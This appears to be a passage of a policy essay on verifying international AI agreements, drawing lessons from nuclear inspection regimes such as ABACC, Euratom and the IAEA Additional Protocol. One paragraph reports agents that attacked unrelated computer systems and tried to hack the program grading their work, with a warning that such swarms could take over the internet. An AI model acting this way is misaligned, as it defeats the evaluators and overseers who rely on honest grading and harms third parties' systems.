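The IAEA's case for the protocol concerns undeclared material. The finding that Brazil quoted covers only declared material, and a second inspector who checks the same list makes it more likely that the list is correct, but not that it is complete. There is no particular evidence that either country has a secret programme today, but under the present rules the IAEA would have difficulty detecting one.

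ABACC might know more than it could learn through its formal powers alone, because Argentine and Brazilian engineers have worked together for decades and would probably hear rumours. But other governments cannot examine such knowledge, and the private doubts of 2012 suggest that it did not fully satisfy Argentina either.

Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine will test the system further. The four-party agreement lets a state use nuclear material in a submarine under special procedures instead of the ordinary ones. Brazil says the submarine will carry conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium. Since 2022 it has been working out procedures with ABACC and the IAEA to confirm, without revealing the submarine's secrets, that none of the fuel goes to weapons. An AI inspectorate would face a similar problem whenever a government wanted to use declared chips for military work.

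### Why neither country moves first

Argentina has come closer than Brazil to accepting the protocol. Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, reports that key advisers to President Mauricio Macri thought signing would serve the country's interests. Argentina exports nuclear technology, so it would gain more than Brazil from greater foreign confidence. A group of prominent Argentine academics and security specialists objected that signing without Brazil would end the system the two countries had built.

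The work of preparing the expanded declaration was another obstacle. Hibbs reports that Argentine officials told American counterparts it might be the main one. He adds that other countries with complex nuclear industries took five years or more to implement the protocol successfully.

La Nación's opinion article *Armas nucleares, fuente de tensión geopolítica*, published before the 2026 conference, said Argentina had signalled that it would join the Additional Protocol once Brazil could do the same. In its May statement, Brazil again called additional protocols voluntary, and it tied non-proliferation to disarmament by the nuclear-armed states.

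Publicly, Argentina was no closer to joining the protocol in 2026. On 12 May it asked the conference to add the word "voluntary" to a draft paragraph on the protocol and to delete "as soon as possible" from the appeal for states to conclude one (Argentina, 2026). It also wanted a paragraph recognising bilateral and regional inspection. In the *Discurso del Sr. Ministro de Relaciones Exteriores, Comercio Internacional y Culto* (Argentina, 2026), the foreign minister called ABACC a model that other regions could copy. He also praised the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, a fellow Argentine.

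ABACC seems to have made each country's decision to accept inspection depend on the other's. That helped in 1991, when neither would have opened its plants alone. It has since given the more willing partner a reason to wait for the less willing one, and the IAEA has no obvious way to change that.

### Euratom accepts both

Six Western European countries founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957. Its inspectors work for the European Commission, whereas ABACC borrows inspectors from governments for each visit. Euratom's inspectors deal directly with the companies that run nuclear plants. The founding treaty gives them access at all times to places, data and people connected with the material they safeguard. The Commission can penalise a company that breaks the rules, and the most severe penalty is taking away its nuclear material.

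During the NPT negotiations, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom inspections amounted to Western allies inspecting themselves. A 1973 agreement resolved this by having the IAEA verify Euratom's findings and make independent measurements. The four-party agreement in South America later followed much the same pattern.

The two regions acted differently after 1997. The EU's members signed the Additional Protocol in 1998, and it is in force in all 27 current members. Under the protocol for members without nuclear weapons, the Commission reports on matters such as uranium mines, which it already monitored, and governments report on their fuel-cycle research and the factories that make sensitive equipment. IAEA inspectors can ask to visit places that Euratom's routine work does not cover.

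Euratom still operates more than twenty years after the protocol took effect, so accepting wider IAEA access need not destroy a regional system. The Argentine critics could reply that the EU has far more holding it together than a two-country agency does. Kassenova suggests addressing their fear by giving ABACC itself the authority to look for undeclared activity, so that it would have more to do under the protocol than it has now.

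### When a regional body becomes an excuse

A regional body supplements a universal rule if its members accept the same international access as everyone else and its inspectors reduce the work left for international inspectors. It acts as an exemption if membership lets countries avoid part of that access. Euratom supplements the international rules. ABACC supplements the older safeguards agreement, but Argentina and Brazil use it as a reason not to accept the Additional Protocol.

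The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 rule on enrichment technology encouraged the use of regional inspection as an excuse not to adopt the Additional Protocol. The rule accepted a regional system only "pending" a protocol, but Kassenova notes that Brazil's foreign ministry described ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency, as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol". The bilateral safeguards agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia could become another such excuse.

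International inspectors can still rely in part on a good regional body's findings. In *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, Marzo (2025) argues that the IAEA has never seriously worked out how to do so. Marzo, who has served as ABACC's secretary, calculates that states in Euratom and ABACC account for about 37% of the IAEA's safeguards spending. He proposes that the IAEA use auditing and statistics to assess regional findings, and says it has ignored studies of such methods since the 1990s.

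The arithmetic can be shown with an invented AI example. A regional body has inspected 100 data centres and reported them all clean, but it has covered up violations at five. International inspectors choose 20 of the 100 at random and check them again. The chance that they miss all five is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

so they have a 68% chance of finding at least one, provided that they recognise a violation when they see it. If they check 40 sites, the chance rises to about 93%. Checking fewer than half the sites would therefore make a systematic cover-up quite risky. It works less well against one protected site, which a sample of 40 has only a 40% chance of including, and no sample of the declared 100 can include a secret 101st.

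This suggests that international inspectors could rely on regional colleagues for much of the routine counting and spend the time they save looking for undeclared sites. Marzo's conditions for a credible regional system include independence from governments, well-trained inspectors, methods compatible with the IAEA's, and steady funding. He also points out that the IAEA has never published the standard a regional system must meet to count as effective. An AI treaty could include such a standard from the start, which would make it harder for a group of states to set up a weak inspectorate and demand an exemption.

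### Who inspects whom

ABACC is unusual because its inspectors are nationals of the rival country who work for a joint agency. In most bilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other directly. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms, dating from 1959 to 2015, in 31 arms control agreements. It uses data from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden.

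| Type of agreement | Mechanisms | Parties inspect each other | An institution inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 61 | 95% | 5% |
| Multilateral | 38 | 53% | 47% |

Even in the multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in just over half the mechanisms. The rest relied on an institution, either one the treaty had created (26%) or an existing one (21%). A group of states can therefore agree on inspection without first building a new body like the IAEA.

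Institutions handled only about a fifth of all mechanisms, but they handled 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections, which a party requests because it suspects a violation. Institutions also tended to have access to wider areas, while parties inspecting each other concentrated on particular items, such as individual weapons. Inspecting items mainly tests whether a declaration is correct, and searching a wider area is more useful for testing whether it is complete.

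Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters when relations are adversarial. That is plausible, but 13 mechanisms is a small sample, and the data cover what negotiators wrote into agreements rather than how well the inspections worked. Two rivals may also have inspected each other only because no available third party was acceptable to both.

They recommend starting AI oversight with bilateral arrangements between governments and AI companies while preparing an international inspectorate. Starting with bilateral arrangements is sensible, but their data offer little support for it. Parties to arms control agreements can usually inspect each other, whereas a company cannot inspect its government.

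### The European Union

The EU already has inspection powers over AI companies. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models began on 2 August 2026. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents, including details of the computing used in training. If these are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code.

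If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order the company to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers are stronger than those of any AI evaluator that depends on a company's invitation.

The EU AI Act reaches much more compute than the EU hosts, because it applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company trained it. All the countries outside the United States and China together host only about 10% of known compute, but if the main American developers want European customers, the AI Office can ask them about training runs in Texas. Nobody can put a firm percentage on the share of compute the Act reaches.

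The AI Office can ask about the data centre in Texas but has no right under these provisions to go there and count the chips. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its rules on general-purpose models mostly do not cover a model that a company develops for research and never puts on the market. A secret government project could fall outside the system entirely. The AI Office has more reach outside the EU than Euratom's inspectors do, but a weaker right to enter sites within it.

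Other countries might trust the EU AI Office's findings about a particular model, since Europe has few leading AI companies to protect and the Commission would have to defend a penalty in court. But the American government already regards some European technology rules as unfair to American companies, and would probably dispute an unwelcome finding. China would have no way to repeat the evaluation. The AI Office could still do for AI what Euratom does for nuclear material, if an international body could check its work and inspect what the Office cannot.

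### The United States and China

An arrangement between the United States and China could cover about 90% of known compute. Each country's inspectors would check the other's data centres, perhaps through a joint secretariat like the one in Daley's imagined agreement.

ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Argentina and Brazil, is an encouraging precedent for bilateral AI inspection, but not a close one. CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign-policy institute, attributes the agency's survival to its distance from the two foreign ministries, continuity among technical experts, symmetrical inspection, and a shared interest in avoiding a nuclear arms race. It doubts that these conditions extend even to cooperation on minerals between the same two countries. Kassenova adds that competition between Argentina and Brazil never became an arms race. American and Chinese AI companies, by contrast, are competing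 hard, and both governments see military value in the technology.

Treating the United States and China equally would also be difficult. In 2011, according to NTI, ABACC carried out 65 inspections in Argentina and 45 in Brazil, which is close enough for neither side to feel singled out. The United States has about five times as much known compute as China. Suppose it has 100 large data centres and China has 20 of the same size. Ten visits to each country would cover half of China's sites and a tenth of America's, which China could call unfair. If inspectors instead visited a tenth of the sites in each country, the United States could object to receiving ten visits while China received two.

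Inspection between the United States and Russia is a closer precedent. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces, which shows that hostile governments can open very sensitive sites to each other. Those inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The treaty had no outside inspectorate to continue the visits when relations between the two governments worsened.

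Other countries might give some weight to the findings of inspections between the United States and China, because each government would want to catch the other cheating. But the two could also agree to keep a violation quiet, or choose limits that left both free to do what worried everyone else. Argentina and Brazil faced a milder version of this suspicion, and they signed the agreement that brought in the IAEA only five months after creating ABACC. The United States and China could likewise give an outside body their inspection reports and the right to make its own measurements. If they refused, their arrangement might still reduce the danger between them, but it would give other countries little independent assurance.

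### A middle power as verifier

A country without leading AI companies would have less to gain from abusing the role of inspector. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) makes this case for Australia. An inspector from a country with its own frontier companies might go easy on them or use a visit to learn a rival's methods. Australia has no such companies and has long experience in nuclear and chemical verification.

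The article acknowledges that Australia, as an American ally, is unlikely to be trusted equally in Beijing and Washington, so it proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral inspection body. Its inspectors could reach almost no important compute on their own authority. They could reach most of the world's compute if the United States and China both invited them, but they would lose all of that access if either invitation lapsed.

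One might balance an inspection team by letting each side choose some of its members. The 1953 armistice that stopped the Korean War set up such a commission to check that neither side was bringing in reinforcements. One side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the other chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The members often disagreed along the same lines as the sides that had chosen them, and the American-led UN Command ended the inspections in South Korea in 1956. An AI inspection team would need a rule for reaching findings when its members disagreed, or at least a duty to publish both views.

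The Lowy Institute points to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as proof of what Australia can do. In 1996, one state was blocking the text in negotiations that required consensus, so Australia took it directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The treaty is still not in force, which suggests that a middle power can rescue a text without being able to make the leading powers ratify it. Its monitoring network was built anyway, and Australia hosts 21 of the stations. They can detect signs of a nuclear explosion from a distance, without access to the country that carried it out, but AI inspectors have no equally good way to work from outside.

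Australia could be more useful at first as a place to test inspection equipment. It has 160 data centres and 90 more in development. The article proposes that the government support voluntary trials in which operators install monitoring devices and give researchers access. Power monitoring is an obvious candidate, since Kimpson's results come from a much smaller experiment. But Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, about A$7.5 million a year, and no explicit mandate to do verification. By comparison, the IAEA's regular safeguards budget is around €150 million a year, which Marzo considers too small.

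## What if states refuse until the leading powers accept duties of their own?

Some governments will probably refuse AI inspection until the United States and China accept it, and they would have a stronger case than the nuclear holdouts. Egypt and Brazil have refused the Additional Protocol for decades, partly because other countries keep nuclear weapons. The IAEA could still do most of its job, which was to stop more countries from building the bomb, but an AI inspectorate that exempted the two leading powers would miss about 90% of known compute.

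### Egypt and Israel

Egypt renounced nuclear weapons when it ratified the NPT in 1981. Its neighbour Israel has never joined the treaty and almost certainly has nuclear weapons. In 1995, NPT members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely and adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution, and Egypt accepted the extension partly in return for it. No such zone exists 31 years later. Egypt can argue that it has made its concessions and is still waiting for the other side's, and that the protocol is one of the few things it can still withhold.

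According to UNIDIR, Egypt refuses to accept the protocol until Israel joins the NPT. To join, Israel would have to give up its weapons and open all its nuclear material to the IAEA, so in practice Egypt is refusing indefinitely. Syria has taken a similar position.

Egypt also stays out of the Chemical Weapons Convention and gives Israel's nuclear status as the reason, which suggests a settled policy rather than an excuse invented for one agreement.

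But Egypt may have other reasons. Between 2004 and 2006 the IAEA found discrepancies that pointed to possible undeclared processing of nuclear material there. UNIDIR notes that without the protocol, inspectors cannot resolve them unless Egypt chooses to give access. Hibbs adds that some diplomats describe Egypt as opposed in principle to any further verification commitments, and that Egyptian officials bring up Israel only sometimes. If those diplomats are right, Egypt might refuse the protocol even if Israel disarmed.

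### Brazil and its submarine

Brazil's constitution restricts nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and the country already admits two sets of inspectors. From Brazil's point of view, countries that kept their nuclear weapons are asking a country with none to show again that it isn't building any. Its defence ministry has said that Brazil will accept no further non-proliferation commitments until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament.

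Brazil also wants to protect its naval reactor programme. The navy developed the country's centrifuges, and under the protocol Brazil would have to declare the workshops that make their parts and might have to let inspectors in. The model text does not list military secrets among the grounds for managed access, which is the usual answer to concerns about secrecy. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) notes that the United States added national security as a ground in its own protocol. The model offers no such clause to a country without nuclear weapons that is building a nuclear submarine, so Brazil can point to a specific difference when it complains of unequal treatment.

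UNIDIR also describes less principled motives. The opposition comes mainly from the defence ministry and the armed forces. Some officers privately want to keep the option of nuclear weapons, although the foreign ministry insists Brazil has no such ambition. The protocol would also give the IAEA a right to ask about old nuclear waste, and Brazil may fear an embarrassing negotiation over it. American officials tried to persuade Brazil in 2008 and early 2012 but failed.

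### New burdens and late benefits

The Non-Aligned Movement makes a broader version of Brazil's argument. It says extra safeguards must not reduce the rights of states that "have renounced the nuclear-weapon option" (quoted by Hiroshima for Global Peace). These states accepted one set of inspections in the 1970s. After Iraq cheated, other governments asked all of them to accept more. The nuclear-weapon states have had a duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith since 1970, but it has no deadline and no inspectorate checks whether they fulfill it.

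Recent events have strengthened this complaint. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that at that spring's review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of both language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations and milder requests for transparency about their own forces.

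The best reply is that inspection mainly protects non-nuclear states from one another. Iraq's secret programme threatened Iran, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia long before it could have threatened the United States. John Carlson told Hibbs that states accept the protocol because they want assurance about their neighbours. A government that refuses inspection to punish Washington for its arsenal also deprives its neighbours of that assurance. This reply is more persuasive in Latin America than in Egypt, where the government worries most about Israel, which is outside the system.

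### A principle or a bargaining position?

Most developing countries have not treated disarmament as a firm condition for joining the Additional Protocol. By 2012, 75 of the Non-Aligned Movement's roughly 120 members had concluded protocols, even though the five nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals. Mexico, which has power reactors and has long campaigned for disarmament, had objected to additional safeguards burdens in international meetings but brought its protocol into force soon after the 2010 review conference. South Africa, which dismantled its own nuclear weapons and so has better standing than anyone to demand that others do the same, joined in 2002 and supports universal adoption.

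These countries were not necessarily inconsistent, since a state can object to a compulsory protocol and still join voluntarily. But their record shows that most governments did not make their own acceptance depend on disarmament.

New START was at least a partial test of Brazil's condition. The treaty took effect in February 2011, reduced American and Russian deployed weapons, and restored inspections between the two countries. When American officials raised the protocol a year later, Brazil's answer had not changed. Brazil could fairly say that the two countries had not disarmed, since each still had thousands of warheads. But it has never said how much progress would be enough, which makes it easier for a government that would rather not join to keep refusing.

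Disarmament therefore looks like a real grievance for both governments, though probably not the only reason either refuses. Hibbs thought a change of leaders might help, because officials in these countries had committed themselves so strongly to the argument. He also warned that bullying would be counterproductive. Both countries have changed presidents several times since 2012 and still have no protocol.

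An AI agreement could test more directly whether unequal treatment is the real reason for such refusals. A government that raised this objection could sign at once, on the written condition that inspections there would begin only after the United States and China had both admitted inspectors. Since the government would face no inspections until the inequality ended, refusing even these terms would suggest that it had other reasons for staying out.

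### What the nuclear-weapon states accepted

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspection. They voluntarily signed safeguards agreements, partly to show other countries that inspection would not put them at a commercial disadvantage, and later added Additional Protocols. Uribe and colleagues, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, compared the five protocols with the Model Additional Protocol.

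| State | In force | What it must report | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 2009 | Everything in the model, apart from matters of national security | Yes, with the same exclusion |
| Britain | April 2004 | Activities carried out for or with states without nuclear weapons | Yes, in a limited form |
| France | April 2004 | Much the same as Britain, with one more omission | Yes, but no wide-area sampling |
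| Russia | October 2007 | Activities with states without nuclear weapons, with further omissions | None |
| China | March 2002 | Activities with states without nuclear weapons, with further omissions | None |

The American text looks the most generous because it reproduces the whole model, but its national security exclusion lets the government withhold any activity "with direct national security significance", along with related places and information. The United States can invoke the exclusion on its own and without giving a reason. Uribe and colleagues write that it could, in theory, use this to block complementary access entirely. Russia and China left out the articles on complementary access. If a trading partner of either country has a protocol, the partner also gives the IAEA much of the information that Russia or China reports.

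The United States agreed to conclude a protocol in 1998 as a gesture to non-nuclear states that had criticised the idea throughout the negotiations. It took effect on 6 January 2009. UNIDIR attributes the delay to opposition in Congress and weak support within the Bush administration, while Uribe and colleagues suggest that the national laboratories needed time to prepare for visits. In February 2004, almost five years before the US protocol took effect, President George W. Bush proposed that only countries that had signed the protocol should be allowed to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes.

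The Bush administration also told the IAEA that it saw inspections in the United States as a way to help the agency develop safeguards for use in other countries, not to account for American nuclear material. The IAEA has seen little value in checking countries that already have nuclear weapons, so it has generally spent money on inspections there only when it could learn something useful, such as how to safeguard a new type of plant.

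### Did the gesture persuade anyone?

There is little sign that American acceptance of the protocol persuaded other states to follow. About eight states with comprehensive safeguards agreements brought protocols into force each year in the four years before the American protocol took effect, and about nine a year did in the three years and a few months afterwards. The IAEA was expanding its outreach to small countries at the time, which could easily explain the difference. Egypt, Brazil, Argentina, Syria and Venezuela stayed out.

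Many important states, including Japan, Indonesia and most of the EU, had also joined without waiting for the United States.

Equal duties might still persuade some states, but the nuclear record gives almost no evidence either way because the weapon states never offered them. Egypt asked for Israel to disarm and Brazil asked for progress on disarmament, but they got an American declaration with a national security exclusion and a Russian one that let no inspectors in. AI negotiators can learn from this that symbolic concessions achieve very little.

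### Why exemption matters more for AI

The nuclear system could tolerate exempting the five recognized nuclear-weapon states because its inspectors were looking for new nuclear powers. Everyone already knew that the five had weapons, so inspecting an American reactor would not have served that purpose. Whether exempting the leading AI powers makes sense likewise depends on what governments want inspection to achieve.

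| Purpose of AI inspection | Effect of exempting the United States and China |
|---|---|
| Stop dangerous abilities from spreading to more countries | Inspectors can still do much of the job |
| Limit the most powerful training runs | Inspectors miss nearly all of them |
| Let the two rivals trust each other's promises | Inspectors see neither rival |
| Find out about accidents during training | Inspectors miss the companies most likely to have them |

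The last row describes a real problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. If an inspection system had covered 191 countries but exempted the United States, its inspectors would have had no right to visit either company.

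The leading powers could reply that they still need assurance about everyone else. This argument is reasonable and gets stronger with time. Suppose again that the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A country with a hundredth of a leader's compute could then match the leader's present model in a little over four years without buying another chip. If today's best models can help someone break into power grids or design a pathogen, the United States and China will want to know who else is about to have one. Inspecting the other 10% of compute would help them find out.

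It would also reproduce the part of the NPT that developing countries resent most. Two countries would keep the most capable systems and send inspectors to make sure nobody else caught up. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT at least promised to disarm eventually, though they have done little about it. The leading AI powers have made no comparable promise and have no obvious reason to, since AI has commercial uses that nuclear warheads lack.

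If American training were left to American inspectors, companies and law while an international body covered everyone else, other governments would depend on American regulators for their own safety, with no way to check the regulators' work. Nuclear safety is handled in roughly this way, with each country licensing its own reactors. But a reactor accident mostly harms the country that failed to prevent it and its neighbours, whereas a swarm of misbehaving agents could reach any computer on the internet.

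### What other governments ask for

Governments other than the leading AI powers have mostly asked for technology and a share in writing the rules, and have said much less about inspection. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent, including computing infrastructure. The leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Egypt and Iran as well as China, India and Russia, met in Rio de Janeiro that July. They called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology.

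China has tried to build an institution around these demands. Later in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies. A year later, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Brazil, Venezuela, Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon among them, and describes the body as a way to shape AI governance outside the UN system. Three of those six have no Additional Protocol in force.

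President Xi Jinping said the World AI Cooperation Organization would "answer the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises the founding agreement, under which the body is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The summary mentions no power to inspect anyone, including China.

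Xi also promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. If the places were shared equally among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, each country would get seven or eight a year. The offer is modest, but unlike the NPT's promise of nuclear technology, it includes a specific number and a deadline.

China's position is awkward because it is a leading AI power that also speaks as an aggrieved outsider. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and for Washington to keep advanced chips from China. The Chinese commerce ministry described his essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). One Chinese commentator, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation with China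 while openly trying to widen the American lead. This complaint closely resembles the nuclear holdouts' argument, but is harder to dismiss because Amodei does recommend both.

The complaint would be more persuasive if China offered to open its own data centres. China, with about 15% of known compute, can reasonably ask why the United States, with 75%, should set the rules, but it can't speak for countries with almost none while keeping its own data centres closed to them.

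### American law for American companies

Amodei's proposals from November 2026 are the most detailed description by a leading company's head of duties that company should accept. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for American legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or put one to use internally, and would report serious incidents.
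- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor.
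- Legislation would also moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

A law like this would go much further than the nuclear-weapon states' protocols, which left out the most sensitive activities. Amodei's rules would apply to the largest training runs first, and the power to block training goes beyond any power the IAEA has.

However, it would give foreign governments little direct assurance. The evaluators and regulators would answer to American authorities, and the Brazilian or Chinese government would have to take their findings on trust. Amodei also pairs the rules with tighter restrictions on China's access to chips and data centres. That makes sense as American policy, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but the package offers China very little.

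The law may also never pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but one expert Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass. Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, and that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei has suggested that a law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's 14 days.

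### Tools before duties

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, a request that should be easier to agree on. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and stressed that the letter asked for preparation for later coordination, not a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

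The letter doesn't commit anyone to being inspected. But if engineers from many countries helped design the verification tools, governments that don't lead in AI would gain some of the influence they ask for, and they might trust the results more. IFP, a Washington research institute, recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly build technical capacity for verification, and that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but each side decides what to report, so the hotline resembles a voluntary declaration with no inspectors to check it.

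### Inspectors on both sides

Leading powers have accepted intrusive inspection before, when their rival accepted the same. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount this in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an article from the Alva Myrdal Centre.

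*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes something comparable for AI, arguing that the United States and China need not wait for cheat-proof technology because they could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators would already have that kind of access at American companies. Letting the other country choose some of them would be a very large further step, because an auditor with an employee's access to an AI company could learn how to copy its best model, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk could do their job from outside the factory. A more realistic start might be to let foreign inspectors count chips and read meters, and leave code to evaluators that both sides accept.

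Equal duties would not have equal effects, either. If the United States and China both stopped adding compute tomorrow, the United States would still have about five times as much. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. They are probably right about what China will refuse, since the NPT also froze a ranking and India never accepted its place in it. Threats might get China to negotiate, but they would confirm its suspicion that slowing down is an American strategy.

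The leading companies also attach conditions. According to Fudan University's AI governance centre, which analysed an Anthropic report, the company holds that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one. It would therefore pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, with effective verification. The states that refuse inspection reason the same way. Since each side is waiting for the other, the duties would have to start on the same day.

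The most ambitious proposal would bind the leading powers first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict its own large training runs and verify the limits by tracking chips. This would remove the complaint that the leading powers are exempt. But the country furthest ahead would have to give up the most, which Anthropic and others who argue that democracies must lead in AI would find hard to accept.

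### A share of the compute

Governments that want compute could receive it in return for accepting inspection. Suppose the two leaders hold 18 million of the 20 million advanced chips in the earlier imaginary world. If they set aside 1%, or 180,000 chips, for 100 countries that accepted inspection, each country could use 1,800. At the efficiency assumed before, those chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, enough for two training runs at the EU's threshold.

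The chips could stay in data centres that inspectors already visit, and the countries could use them over the network. That would make the offer easier to supervise than giving away hardware, though a government that worried about being cut off would value it less. UNIDIR made a similar suggestion about the nuclear protocol, expecting developing countries to be more receptive if the IAEA also supported their development plans.

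Non-nuclear states have spent fifty years arguing about whether the NPT's promises of technology and disarmament were kept, partly because the treaty didn't specify how much of either was owed. An AI agreement could state how many chip-hours the leading powers must provide to other states each year, and suspend the recipients' inspection duties if the leading powers failed to deliver. The leading powers would then be more likely to deliver, because otherwise they would lose the assurance that inspections give them.

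### Alarms that need no accuser

Even if the leading powers accept duties, they may still shield their allies from inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that governments tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected state, because the accusation would offend that power. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to request challenge inspections since 1997 and went decades without using it.

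They propose an automatic trigger. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and an unexplained anomaly in a country's compute would lead to an inspection without any government having to accuse another. The Additional Protocol already removes some of the need for accusations, since IAEA staff can ask for access on their own initiative. An automatic trigger would also take the decision away from staff who might fear for their budget.

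The result then depends on where governments set the threshold for unexplained compute. Suppose inspectors compare declared and measured compute every 90 days at 100 American and 20 Chinese data centres, each with 20,000 chips. At sites with no hidden runs, the two figures differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 3%. Suppose also that a company hides one run of 10²⁵ operations by splitting it equally across three sites, which adds 5.4 percentage points to the difference at each.

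| Gap that triggers a visit | False alarms in the United States | False alarms in China | Chance of catching the hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9 a year | 2 a year | 80% |
| 9% | 1 every two years | 1 every nine years | 30% |

The lower trigger catches most cheating but sends inspectors to about eleven innocent sites a year. Governments would argue over which trigger to choose, but they would do so before anyone knew which country the next alarm would concern. That is easier than arguing over whether to accuse a particular ally of China or the United States.

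The trigger is less useful when the violator is a leading power. Most of the data would come from that country's grid operators, cloud companies and chip sellers, and its government could order them to stop reporting or to send false figures. It could also refuse the visit. The agreement would need meters that inspectors install and seal, and a rule that a missing reading counts as an anomaly and is reported to every member at once.

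Outsiders would also need people able to interpret an alarm. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. Most people qualified to inspect those companies already work for them. Taking part in inspections would so be worth more to other countries if the leading powers also paid to train inspectors from elsewhere.
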